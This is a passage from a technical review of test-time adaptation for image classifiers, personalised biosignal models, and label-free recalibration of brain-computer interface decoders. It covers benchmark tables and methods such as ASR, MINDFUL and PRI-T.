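| ETA (filtering) | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (filtering and penalty) | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (filtering and resets) | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The methods in the last three rows all filter their training examples in the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of the other safeguards. Filtering alone did well on the usual sequence but collapsed on the longer one. Adding either an anchor to the original weights or regular resets prevented the collapse. The anchor was less dependable than the resets, since EATA, which uses the anchor, did worse than the frozen network when Press and colleagues switched to a vision transformer.

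Resetting the model loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. Its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The interval between resets hardly mattered on a separate set of corruptions, where accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval tested from 500 to 2,000 updates.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Many methods still fail on long streams. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated four standard image sequences 20 times each and added a CCC stream. They tested four teacher–student methods on all five streams with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 combinations, the method ended up at least one percentage point less accurate than the frozen network. When they froze the teacher at its original weights, this happened in only three.

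The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because the two receive different versions of each image, and matching the teacher's predictions trains the student to ignore the differences. The teacher's mistakes remain but do not compound. The table shows average accuracy over the five streams. AdaContrast is a teacher–student method that also trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of an image.

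| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| New statistics only | 42.1% | 46.4% |
| Tent | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| CoTTA | 16.9% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| AdaContrast | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 48.8% | 50.4% |
| EATA | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 46.2% | 53.3% |

Three years after its publication, RDumb had the highest average with batches of 64. CoTTA's extra training gave no average improvement over new statistics alone at either batch size, even with a frozen teacher.

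Freezing the teacher can also reduce accuracy. On repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, ordinary CoTTA reached 52.8%, the best result of any method, but only 35.4% with a frozen teacher. However, the share of images that the original network got right and ordinary CoTTA got wrong was still growing. In a related test, a teacher that updated ten times more slowly than usual did better than a frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100. The better choice therefore depends on how long the stream will last, which an operator seldom knows.

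Resetting a model on a fixed schedule discards useful learning along with the errors. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes ASR, a method that resets only when predictions concentrate in a few classes. ASR averages the network's raw scores over a batch, converts them into class probabilities and computes Σ p log p. With 1,000 classes, this sum is −6.9 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when one class has probability 1. If the sum rises above its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, with more layers reset for a larger rise. A penalty also pulls important weights back towards values learned earlier in the stream.

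Both kinds of reset were added to ROID, which continually blends the original weights into the current ones. The last two columns show results for a stream in which four severe corruptions recurred 20 times.

| Resets | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | First visit | 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% | 35.6% | 35.8% |
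| ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 35.7% | 43.0% |

ASR's advantage was largest on the hard stream and when corruptions came back. In a separate test, resetting the whole network each time, instead of keeping the early layers, lowered ASR's accuracy on the hard stream from 21.4% to 16.0%. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of a hard CCC stream, which may have inflated its results there, though the same settings also worked on the other datasets.

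A more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even when it reset a network that was adapting correctly. So, as with the drift alarms that Gower-Winter and colleagues studied, better accuracy does not prove that the trigger detects what its designers intended.

Results for the same safeguard can also differ between research groups. Hoang and colleagues' PeTTA slows its updates as the network's features move away from their original values. On CCC streams where the frozen network scored about 17%, Sójka and colleagues measured 13% for PeTTA, while Lim and colleagues measured 23%.

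Mixed streams need methods that do not assume neighbouring inputs are alike. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) shuffled all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions together. Its method adapts to each image separately and had an error of 44.6%, compared with 50.7% for ROID, while CoTTA's accuracy fell drastically. *MoETTA* (2025) argues that a mixture of corruptions is too narrow and proposes a benchmark that adds other kinds of shift, such as artistic renditions of objects.

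Most of these comparisons set no time limit. In a live system, inputs keep arriving while the network updates, and some may have to go to a fallback model. *Tempora* (2026) reports that rankings without time limits fail to predict rankings with them. A system that runs for years could also face thousands of shifts. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that most evaluations cover tens at most and rely mainly on artificial corruptions.

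### Where the methods work

The case for test-time adaptation is strongest when the inputs are degraded but keep their meaning, the same fault affects many inputs in a row, and each batch contains a typical mix of classes. Dust on a factory camera or a new hospital scanner could meet these conditions. Recomputing normalisation statistics from the corrupted images improved all 25 standard image networks that Schneider and colleagues tried, and most of the benefit came from the first 32 to 64 images. Networks specially trained to resist corruption also improved, with the accuracy of the best rising from 65.2% to 70.3%.

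These conditions also suggest trying new statistics alone before entropy minimisation. New statistics beat the frozen network on every stream in Press and colleagues' comparison, and because no learned weights change, errors cannot build up. But when Sójka and colleagues moved a network from photographs to other kinds of picture, new statistics in batches of ten lowered its accuracy from 54.7% to 49.6%. Entropy minimisation can add several more points of accuracy, but on a long stream it needs resets or an anchor. All of these methods miss a change confined to P(y|x), and they may make the model more confident in answers that are no longer right.

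Researchers have also applied these methods to brain-signal decoders. In *Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision...*, Duan, Hao and colleagues (2025) update a decoder after every trial. In *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph...*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use Tent and CoTTA as baselines.

A large language model that updated during use could, in principle, collapse in the same way as the image classifiers. If it were trained only to be confident in its own answers, it could reach zero entropy by always giving the same one. The image benchmarks do not show whether this would happen, how soon, or whether resets would add as little overhead.

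## What a personal model gains and how quickly it goes out of date

A population model can be wrong for some people before anything has changed, as the warning device's two groups of users showed. A model fitted to a person's own labelled data can correct this, but one person supplies few labels, and the relation between that person's inputs and labels may change.

Much of the evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces, whose developers have usually fitted a separate decoder (the model that turns brain activity into commands) for each user. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, which needs no surgery but gives a weak, blurred signal. Implanted electrodes, such as arrays of 96 fine contacts in the part of the brain that controls movement, record nearby neurons and allow faster, more precise control. To calibrate either kind of interface, the user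 attempts or imagines a set series of movements, so that the operator knows the correct label for each stretch of signal. The user cannot do anything else with the device during calibration.

### Why people differ and why one person's signal changes

*Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a review of EEG interfaces, reports that signals often differ more between people than between the mental tasks a decoder has to distinguish. Skull thickness and the folding of the cortex affect how brain activity reaches each electrode. Within one person, the signal changes with fatigue, attention, mood and sleep. It also changes when electrodes move or their gel dries, and as practice concentrates activity in a smaller area of the brain.

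These differences limit how much other people's data can help. Saha and Baumert (2020), in *Intra- and Inter-subject Variability in EEG-Based Sensorimotor Brain Computer Interface*, cite one experiment in which accuracy was 90% for one pair of people and 63% for another. They also cite estimates that 15–30% of users cannot produce a signal clear enough to control this type of interface. A personal model has little to learn from those users' signals.

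Implanted electrodes avoid the skull and the gel, but the array can shift slightly, the surrounding tissue reacts to it and its materials degrade. Individual neurons can also change which movements they respond to, and users may change their mental strategy.

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband developed at Meta that reads the electrical activity of muscles. Recordings of the same gesture from different people or sessions often differed as much as recordings of different gestures. Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate model for each of 100 people, and 98% of those people got better results from their own model than from anyone else's. They also looked for clusters of similar users who could have shared a model, but found no obvious ones.

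### Personal data against the population mean

A simple estimation problem shows when personal data are worth using. Suppose an operator wants to estimate one number for a person, such as their usual signal strength during a gesture. People's true values vary around the population mean with variance 0.04, and each observation has a noise variance of 1. Using the population mean for everyone gives an expected squared error of 0.04. Averaging n of the person's own observations gives an expected squared error of 1/n, so it takes 25 observations to match the accuracy of the population mean.

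This assumes that the person's value stays the same. If it drifts by 0.01 per step, old observations go out of date, and the window formula for steady drift gives a best window of about 27 observations, with a squared error of about 0.055. That is worse than 0.04, so personal data alone are never the better choice, however many observations the operator collects. They would be better only if the drift were slower than about 0.006 per step.

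The value cannot drift in one direction for long without leaving the population's range. If it instead moves up and down at the same speed, the error of a short window falls only to about 0.05.

### Partial pooling

The operator does not have to choose between the two estimates. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of them:

$$\text{estimate} = w\,\bar x_{person} + (1-w)\,\mu_{population}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

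Here τ² is the variance between people (0.04), and σ² is the noise variance (1). The weight on the person's own mean is therefore n/(n + 25), and the expected squared error is 1/(n + 25).

| Personal observations | Weight on personal mean | Error, population mean | Error, personal mean | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
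| 100 | 80% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Partial pooling also makes drifting data useful. Giving the 27-observation window a weight of 42% reduces the error to about 0.023, even though the window alone is less accurate than the population mean. This assumes that the window's error is unrelated to how far the person is from the population mean.

These errors are averages over many people, and partial pooling can make estimates worse for someone unusual. For a person whose true value is 0.6 from the population mean, or three standard deviations, pooling with 25 observations gives a squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the personal mean alone. Partial pooling also needs data from enough people to estimate the population mean and the variance between people.

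Fine-tuning does something similar for a neural network. Training starts from the population model's weights and continues on the person's data. With few training steps or a low learning rate, the result stays close to the population model.

### Gains with muscle signals

Three collections of forearm recordings show the benefit of fine-tuning and a case where it fails. In *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) trained a population network on everyone except one person, then fine-tuned it on one or more labelled repetitions of each gesture from that person. They compared the fine-tuned network with a linear classifier fitted only to the same repetitions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over 42 to 53 classes.

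| Database | People | Population model | Personal, 1 repetition | Fine-tuned, 1 repetition | Personal, 3 repetitions | Fine-tuned, 3 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 27 | 0.103 | 0.363 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.830 |
| DB2 | 40 | 0.198 | 0.671 | 0.796 | 0.857 | 0.967 |
| DB5 | 10 | 0.154 | 0.579 | 0.325 | 0.802 | 0.588 |

The population model was almost useless without personal data. Fine-tuning outperformed the personal classifier on the two larger databases but did clearly worse on the smallest, where the network had learned from only nine other people. Odeyemi and Zhang attribute the worse result to the small number of people. The strength of the personal classifiers on that database cannot fully explain it, because those on DB2 were even stronger and fine-tuning still outperformed them.

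Refitting only the network's final layer worked poorly, with a score of 0.169 after one repetition on DB1. The features learned from other people evidently did not separate a new user's gestures well, so the earlier layers had to change too.

Training on more people reduces the need for personal data but doesn't remove it. Kaifosh and Reardon trained their handwriting model on 6,400 people, and fine-tuning it on 20 minutes of a new user's data still improved median performance by 16%. A model trained on 25 people needed 20 minutes of personal data to match the gain from 14,000 more minutes of other people's data, while one trained on 200 people needed about one minute.

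Fine-tuning the largest model helped 88% of users, but some who already had low error rates got worse. Users for whom the population model worked badly gained most, as one would expect if their signals were far from the average. Fine-tuning on one person and testing on another usually raised the error, by about 9% on average.

The choice of learning method can matter as much as personal data. In Ma, Jiang and Nazarpour (2025), *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration*, a neural network recognised six hand positions in new users with 69.3% accuracy, which rose to 76.7% after fine-tuning on one trial of each position. A random forest reached 76.3% with no personal data and 84.4% with it.

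### Glucose, seizures and mood

People with diabetes differ in their insulin sensitivity, treatment, diet and physical activity, so the same meal can affect their blood glucose differently. Developers have therefore tried training models in stages, starting with pooled data and ending with the individual's own. For 84 children with type 1 diabetes, *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* reports that the best strategy was to train on 380 adults, fine-tune on the children as a group, and then fine-tune on each child. Data from other children are more useful than data from adults for predicting one child's glucose, but the study had fewer children than adults.

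Fully personal glucose models can also work, at least for a short time. *Double-Layer Simplified Complex Interval Neural Network Stacking for Blood Glucose Prediction* reports that personal models reduced the average error by 15.2–17.5% in one group of five patients. In *Predicting postprandial glucose excursions to personalize dietary interventions for type-2 diabetes management*, personal models trained on about six days of data predicted large rises after meals with a mean F1 score of 76%. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to whether the model will work for a particular patient. Studies like these monitor patients for only days, which is too short to show whether the gains last through a change of season, diet or medication.

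Personal labels are even scarcer for seizures. The population detector in *EEG-Based Seizure Detection Using Dual-Branch CNN-ViT Network Integrating Phase and Power Spectrograms* averaged just over 80% accuracy on patients who were not in its training data, but exceeded 90% for only a third of the 24. A personal model might help the others, but it needs examples of their seizures. Some people's seizures follow cycles that a model could learn. *Rhythms in Longitudinal Thalamic Recordings are Linked to Seizure Risk* warns that finding these cycles may take a long calibration period, and that a change in medication may alter them.

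A population model can also do worse outside the clinic. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a frozen seizure detector for the Apple Watch that caught all 19 seizures in hospital monitoring units and all ten in daily life, but the share of correct alarms fell from 68% to 22%, and false alarms rose from 0.05 to 0.13 a day. Only three of the people monitored in daily life had seizures, so a personal model could have learned the others' ordinary movements but not what their seizures looked like.

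An overall score can make a population model of mood look more useful than it is. If differences between people's average moods account for 30% of the variation in a dataset, a model that correctly predicts each person's average every day explains 30% of the variation overall but none of the changes within any person. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions* found this kind of gap in predicting negative emotions from adolescents' writing. Group models explained 11–38% of the variation overall but did much worse when scored one person at a time.

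A fair test of a personal mood model compares it with a simple forecast based on that person's own past. In a year-long study of depressive symptoms, *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, models using phone and wearable data beat this forecast for about three-quarters of participants, though some of the improvements were too small to matter in practice.

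More data does not always favour the personal model. *Applying AI in the Context of the Association Between Device-Based Assessment* describes a stress study in which personal models did better at first but a group model overtook them as data accumulated. A group model with many inputs can keep improving as everyone's data grows, whereas the population mean in the estimation example is a single number that cannot adjust to a person.

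### Loss of accuracy within days

The gains from a personal model can shrink as soon as the next session. Rathee, Raza and colleagues (2021), in *A magnetoencephalography dataset for motor and cognitive imagery-based brain-computer interface*, recorded the magnetic fields of 17 people's brains on two days while they imagined movements, did subtraction or thought of words. Personal classifiers for telling two of these tasks apart averaged 96–99.9% accuracy within the first day's session but only 55–69% on the second day, when guessing would give 50%. The drop probably overstates how much the signal changed, because cross-validation within a session tests the classifier on trials recorded close to its training trials. Second-day accuracy also varied between people, ranging from 50% to 94% for telling imagined hand movements from word generation.

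Rathee and colleagues attribute the loss to covariate shift, but their plots show that the best boundary between tasks also moved in most cases. This suggests that P(y|x) changed too, although a simple classifier's boundary can move under covariate shift alone.

Other interfaces lose less accuracy over a few days. *A Cheonjiin Layout Mental Speller* reports that an EEG spelling system was 85%, 83%, 86% and 82% accurate on four consecutive days without recalibration. *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (Odeyemi and Zhang, 2026) found that a population network for muscle signals kept most of its accuracy in a second session.

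The person-specific part of a muscle signal may go out of date faster than the part that people share. In *Understanding of Task-specific and Subject-specific Components in Surface EMG* (2026), the components that identified a person were less stable across days than those that identified a gesture. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of both the fine-tuned network and the population network became more erratic during the second day, so the personalisation was not all that had gone out of date.

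### Five years of one person's signal

The most detailed description of a changing personal signal comes from recordings of T5, a man who had two 96-electrode arrays in his motor cortex. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years in which he moved a computer cursor by attempting hand movements. They fitted a linear decoder to one session, tested it on later ones and measured two kinds of change.

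Bias is a constant pull on the cursor that appears when neurons' average firing rates change. Wilson and colleagues divided its strength by that of the decoder's output when T5 was pushing hardest towards a target. Tuning is the relation between a neuron's firing and the intended direction of movement. They measured changes in tuning by the angle between the weights of decoders fitted at different times, where 90° means the decoders have nothing in common.

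| Measure (averages or medians) | Within a session | After 1–2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bias relative to full effort | 0.12–0.24 | 0.79 |
| Angle between decoders | 41° | 71° |
| Variation in intended movement explained (R²) | 0.39 | 0.21 |

A bias of 0.79 makes control almost impossible, because the unwanted pull is nearly as strong as the user's greatest effort. Bias is easier to fix than a change in tuning, which is concept drift because it alters which movement a given pattern of activity indicates. In one example, subtracting the new average firing rates raised an old decoder's R² from −0.21 to 0.23, much as new normalisation statistics help an image classifier. In another, tuning had changed so much that the same correction left R² at −0.02, while a newly fitted decoder reached 0.53.

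### MINDFUL: tracking a frozen decoder without labels

An operator can measure a decoder's error directly only when the user's intended movement is known, and in everyday use it seldom is. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, tested whether brain signals alone could show that a frozen decoder was getting worse. They followed T5 for 28 days and another man, T11, for 142 days. Both decoders already corrected for changes in average activity, so most of the remaining loss came from other changes, such as changes in tuning.

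The measure of performance was angle error, the angle between the decoded direction and the direction of the target. Random directions would average 90°. T11's error averaged 26.8° over the first 93 days and 88.4° from day 100 to day 142, so a decoder that had worked for three months became almost useless. T5's error averaged 39.6° in the first week and 58.8° in sessions from day 12 to day 28.

T5's control partly recovered on day 28 rather than declining steadily. In what appear to be the same sessions, Wilson and colleagues found that T5 took 6.8 seconds per target with a frozen decoder on day 14 and 3.6 seconds on day 28, presumably because his brain activity had moved back towards its earlier pattern. An operator who permanently discarded the old decoder after two bad weeks would have lost a decoder that was still useful.

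Pun and colleagues' method, MINDFUL, compares recent signals with a reference from when the decoder worked well:

1. Take recordings from the first session or two and keep only the moments when the angle error was below 4°.
2. Compress the neural signals into a few components, and add the cursor velocity that the decoder produced at that moment and 20 milliseconds earlier.
3. Collect the same features over a moving 60-second window of later use.
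4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the recent distribution and the reference.

For two densities p and q, this divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. If a warning device's share of high readings rises from 20% to 60%, the divergence of the new readings from the old is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5, or about 0.38.

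The correlation between the divergence and the median angle error was 0.93 in T11 and 0.72 in T5. Without the decoder's outputs, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59. The measurements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because successive windows overlapped by 59 seconds and came from only 15 days for T11 and six for T5.

Like any method that monitors only inputs, MINDFUL cannot detect a change confined to P(y|x). It worked because the changes in tuning also altered the overall distribution of brain activity. Users may have added to the effect, since a user who sees the cursor go the wrong way may push harder against the error or pause, and either response changes the signals that the method monitors.

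The method needs known targets in the first session to select the good moments, although for T11 it also worked with a reference from 16 minutes of ordinary web browsing. The alarm level would probably have to be set for each person, since the divergence reached about 2.75 in T11 but only 0.9 in T5. Pun and colleagues suggest using the divergence to trigger recalibration but did not test this.

### Patterns that stay stable for years

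Other recordings suggest that the underlying pattern of neural activity can last much longer than a decoder. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) used electrodes in the parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements, to study two people as they imagined moving an arm towards targets on a screen. The study covered 1,106 days for one person and 871 for the other.

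For each day, they reduced the signals from 96 electrodes to a subspace defined by ten combinations that captured most of the variation. They aligned each pair of days using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted mixtures of two sets of signals that correlate most strongly. They then trained a classifier on one day and tested it on the other. The table shows average accuracy across all pairs of days.

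| Recording site | Chance | Raw signals | Aligned signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior intraparietal area, participant 1 | 25% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Brodmann area 5, participant 1 | 25% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| Postcentral–intraparietal junction, participant 2 | 12.5% | 25.5% | 45.8% |

With aligned signals, accuracy hardly depended on the time between the two days. Reducing the signals to ten combinations without aligning them did no better than using the raw signals, so the improvement came from the alignment.

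This is compatible with the rapid changes in T5 and T11, because the relations between the patterns for different movements can persist while the electrodes record those patterns differently. In T11, the two combinations of signals that best separated directions on the first day accounted for 50% of the variance then, but only 4.4% on day 142. A frozen decoder still uses the original combinations, so it fails even if similar patterns are present in other combinations.

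The stability therefore means that old labelled recordings may remain useful if the operator can work out how the new signals correspond to them, but a personal decoder still needs new data. Bashford and colleagues matched the signals afterwards, using complete recordings from both days, whereas a decoder in use has only the data recorded so far.

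## Recalibrating a personal model during use

Recalibrating a personal model means refitting it to the person's current signal, which an operator can do in several ways. The least demanding is to subtract the signal's new average. The next is to transform the new signal so that its distribution matches the old one, which takes a few minutes of unlabelled data. A third is to infer what the person was trying to do and retrain the decoder with those inferences as pseudo-labels, which also requires a model of the task. The most demanding is another labelled calibration session, which interrupts the person's use of the device.

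### Correcting the mean

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second on average, and a decoder moves the cursor right by 0.1 centimetres a second for each spike above that average. If the average rises to 26, the cursor drifts right at 0.6 centimetres a second while the user rests. Replacing 20 with 26 in the decoder stops the drift. This needs no labels and doesn't change the decoder's weights.

Wilson and colleagues corrected T5's decoder in two stages. Each day he relaxed for 30 seconds, and they adjusted the decoder so that its average output during this rest was zero. While he used the cursor, their software kept estimating the remaining bias in its velocity and subtracting it. The estimate took time to settle, so they excluded the first minute of each decoder's use each day from the results.

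A running average can also count intended movement as bias. If someone scrolls down a page for several minutes, a correction that relies on movements balancing out will start to push the cursor up.

Mean correction recovers much of the lost accuracy if tuning has changed little. Wilson and colleagues examined 239 pairs of T5's sessions in which mean correction gave at least a minimum level of accuracy. They measured r², the squared correlation between the decoder's output and the vector from the cursor to the target. After mean correction, the earlier session's decoder reached a median of 78% of the r² of a decoder fitted to labelled data from the later session.

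### Aligning the new signal with the old one

Alignment is also meant to undo changes in tuning. The canonical correlation analysis that Bashford and colleagues used needs matched recordings of the same movements. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* that everyday movements rarely provide such recordings, because they have no fixed start, end or length.

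Factor-analysis stabilisation, which Degenhart and colleagues published in 2020, needs no matched movements:

1. On a reference day, summarise the activity of all channels by a few factors, which are patterns of activity that many channels share. A table of loadings, L, records how strongly each channel follows each factor. Train the decoder on the factors.
2. On a new day, compute new factors and loadings from unlabelled signals.
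3. Select the channels whose loadings have changed least.
4. For those channels, find the rotation O that brings the new loadings closest to the old ones, by minimising

$$\|L_{old} - L_{new}\,O\|^2$$

5. Rotate the new factors in the same way and feed them to the old decoder.

Suppose there are two factors, and on the reference day channel A has loadings (1, 0) and channel B has (0, 1). On the new day they have (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn restores both, and the old decoder works again. The method fails if too few channels stay stable. The angle is also hard to determine when activity is spread evenly in all directions, because the data then look much the same after any rotation. This may happen when someone moves a cursor equally often in every direction.

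ADAN, the adversarial domain adaptation network, can also correct changes that are not rotations. On the reference day, the operator trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the signals into a few numbers and then reconstructs them, and fits a decoder to the compressed version. On a new day, the operator trains two more networks against each other. The generator learns to transform the new signals so that they resemble the old ones, and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart using the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. The operator then passes the transformed signals to the old decoder.

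Matching distributions does not guarantee that signals are still decoded as the intended movements. If leftward and rightward movements are equally common and produce mirror-image activity, a transformation that swaps them matches the distributions perfectly but reverses the cursor's direction.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on recordings from six monkeys, in seven datasets each covering about 30 to 100 days. The decoders predicted muscle activity or hand movements, with an R² of about 0.72 on the day of training. One day later, the R² after alignment was lower than that of a decoder refitted every day, by 0.11 for factor-analysis stabilisation, 0.06 for ADAN and 0.02 for Cycle-GAN. This gap widened over time for all three methods. Cycle-GAN also learns to transform old signals into new ones, and penalises any round trip that does not return the original signal. Ma and colleagues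 had earlier developed ADAN and tested it on one monkey for two weeks. On the larger collection, they found it sensitive to its settings.

### PRI-T: inferring the target

PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets) uses knowledge of the task instead of the distribution of the signals. Someone steering a cursor is usually heading for a particular target, and the cursor's path gives clues about where that target is. Wilson and colleagues represent this with a hidden Markov model, in which the target is an unseen state that changes from time to time and affects the cursor's observed movement.

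1. Divide the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, any of which may contain the target.
2. Assume that from one 20-millisecond step to the next, the target stays put with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to any other square with equal probability.
3. Score each square by how directly the cursor is moving towards it. If θ is the angle between the cursor's direction and the direction of the square, the score is proportional to

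$$e^{\kappa\cos\theta}$$

where κ is large when the cursor follows the user's aim closely. Near a square, κ falls towards zero because a tiny movement can change the angle completely.

4. Use the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable sequence of targets for the whole recording. Later movements can therefore reveal what the user wanted earlier.
5. Label each moment with the vector ŷ from the cursor to the inferred target. Give it a weight w equal to the square of the highest probability that the model assigns to any one square at that moment.
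6. Fit a new linear decoder D from the neural signals x to these pseudo-labels by minimising

$$\sum_t w_t\,\|\hat y_t - D x_t\|^2$$

The second step prevents the inferred target from jumping whenever the cursor wobbles, because it makes the target about 400,000 times as likely to stay on its current square as to move to any particular other square. If κ is 2 and the cursor turns straight towards a new square, at a right angle to the old one, each time step favours the new square by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Seven such time steps, or 0.14 seconds, are enough to overcome the 400,000-to-1 preference for the old square.

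An earlier method, retrospective target inference (RTI), treats each place the user selects as the target of the preceding movement. It cannot use data from periods without selections, such as when someone is reading or hovering over a menu. PRI-T can use those periods too, but it still needs a user who steers towards fixed places, so it would be poorly suited to drawing.

### Comparisons on pairs of days and over 60 simulated days

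On the same 239 pairs of recorded sessions, factor-analysis stabilisation, ADAN and PRI-T each reached a median of 89–91% of the r² of supervised recalibration, which uses known targets. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and stabilisation raised this to 96%, which suggests that the two make partly different errors. ADAN had outperformed stabilisation in monkeys but did not do so in T5, even though Wilson and colleagues had simplified its decoder and added noise to its training data to reduce overfitting.

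All the methods did badly when the two sessions were far apart. Wilson and colleagues therefore simulated 60 days of cursor control to test whether frequent small recalibrations would work better. They matched the noise and the average rate of change to T5's recordings. Each day's tuning differed from the previous day's by about 24°, and after two weeks the difference from the first day was about 75°. A simulated user saw the cursor with a delay and kept pushing it towards the target. Each method got 400 seconds of data a day.

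The table shows the average time per target on day 60. Trials ended after ten seconds, so an average close to ten means almost every attempt failed. "Chained" methods started from the previous day's result, while the others always started from the first day's decoder.

| Method | From the first day | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder, with cursor speed readjusted | 9.57 s | – |
| Factor-analysis stabilisation | 8.58 s | about 3 s |
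| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| Supervised recalibration | – | 1.54 s |

Both target-inference methods needed chaining to avoid failure. With it, both gave good control, and neither differed significantly from supervised recalibration. Chained stabilisation was about half as fast, and some of its simulated users lost control completely.

With only 80 seconds of data a day, PRI-T's performance after 30 days also did not differ significantly from that of supervised recalibration. RTI did much worse when the simulated signal was weak, because users who rarely reach a target make few selections for it to learn from.

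The simulation favoured chaining by making the amount of change nearly the same every day. Wilson and colleagues argued that future implants with more channels will average out irregular changes. A real signal that changes little for a week and then a lot overnight would be harder to follow.

### Why errors build up in one method and not the other

Chained stabilisation maps today's signal back to the first day's by multiplying the daily rotations together. Each estimated rotation has some error, and later data don't reveal earlier errors. If each day's rotation is off by 5° in a random direction, the total error after 60 days is typically about 39° (5 × √60).

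PRI-T fits a new decoder each day to places on the screen, which do not drift. Yesterday's errors matter only if they make today's inferred targets wrong, and the user's corrections help to prevent that. Suppose an outdated decoder turns every movement 40° to the left. If the user keeps aiming at the target, the cursor still reaches it, along a curve about 1.3 times as long as the direct path. The end of the curve shows where the user was heading, so PRI-T can label each earlier moment with the right direction. Refitting to those labels removes most of the 40° turn.

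A recording lacks these corrections because the user was responding to the decoder in use at the time, not to the one under test. This probably explains why PRI-T did so much better in the simulation than on distant pairs of recorded sessions. It also means the method depends on the user still being able to reach targets.

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by running chained stabilisation until the decoder was misaligned by at least 70°, then continuing for five days with each method. Even with more data, stabilisation did not remove the existing error, and at best it added no further error. RTI and PRI-T both reduced the error far below its starting level.

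### A month of live use

T5 then moved a cursor to random targets over 28 days, using three decoders. One used only mean correction, one used factor-analysis stabilisation, and one used PRI-T. He switched between them in four-minute blocks. Wilson and colleagues recalibrated after each block, using no labelled data after the first day.

PRI-T gave the fastest control throughout, and its lead was largest when T5's tuning differed most from the first day's. Stabilisation was erratic and often no better than mean correction. At the start of each session, T5 also attempted movements without controlling the cursor. In these tests during the second week, the correlation between decoder output and the correct direction was 0.14 (81%) higher for PRI-T than for stabilisation. On day 28 the two methods were about equal, after T5's activity had moved back towards its earlier pattern.

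This comparison does not isolate the benefit of inferring targets. PRI-T chained its updates, building each decoder on the previous one, while stabilisation always aligned the signal to day 0. The simulation had already shown how much chaining matters. Switching decoders every few minutes may also have kept T5 from settling into the stable patterns that stabilisation relies on. The live comparison did not include supervised recalibration, so it does not show how close PRI-T came to matching it.

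Everyday use is less orderly than a target task, so Wilson and colleagues also tested the methods on recordings of T11, the other participant, writing emails, browsing and reading. They chose three sessions in which T11's control was good, trained decoders on these periods and scored them on separate blocks with known targets. PRI-T generally needed less data than RTI, and most of its advantage came in the first 20 minutes. As data accumulated, it came closer to a decoder trained on known targets but did not match it. Weighting moments by confidence improved results with T5's data but worsened them with T11's, so an operator would need to check that setting for each person.

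Wilson and colleagues cite two other live tests that lasted about as long, 30 days with RTI in one person and 29 days with another self-training method in monkeys. Factor-analysis stabilisation had previously been tested live for five days, also in monkeys.

### Covariance alignment for EEG

In many EEG interfaces, the user imagines one of a few movements, so there is often no cursor path to infer a target from. Researchers rely more on alignment and on pseudo-labels from the decoder.

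The usual alignment adjusts the covariance matrix, which records the power of each channel and how channels vary together. Let Xᵢ be the signals from one trial, with a row for each channel and a column for each moment. Then compute the average covariance and divide it out:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_i X_i^{\top}, \qquad \tilde X_i = \bar R^{-1/2} X_i$$

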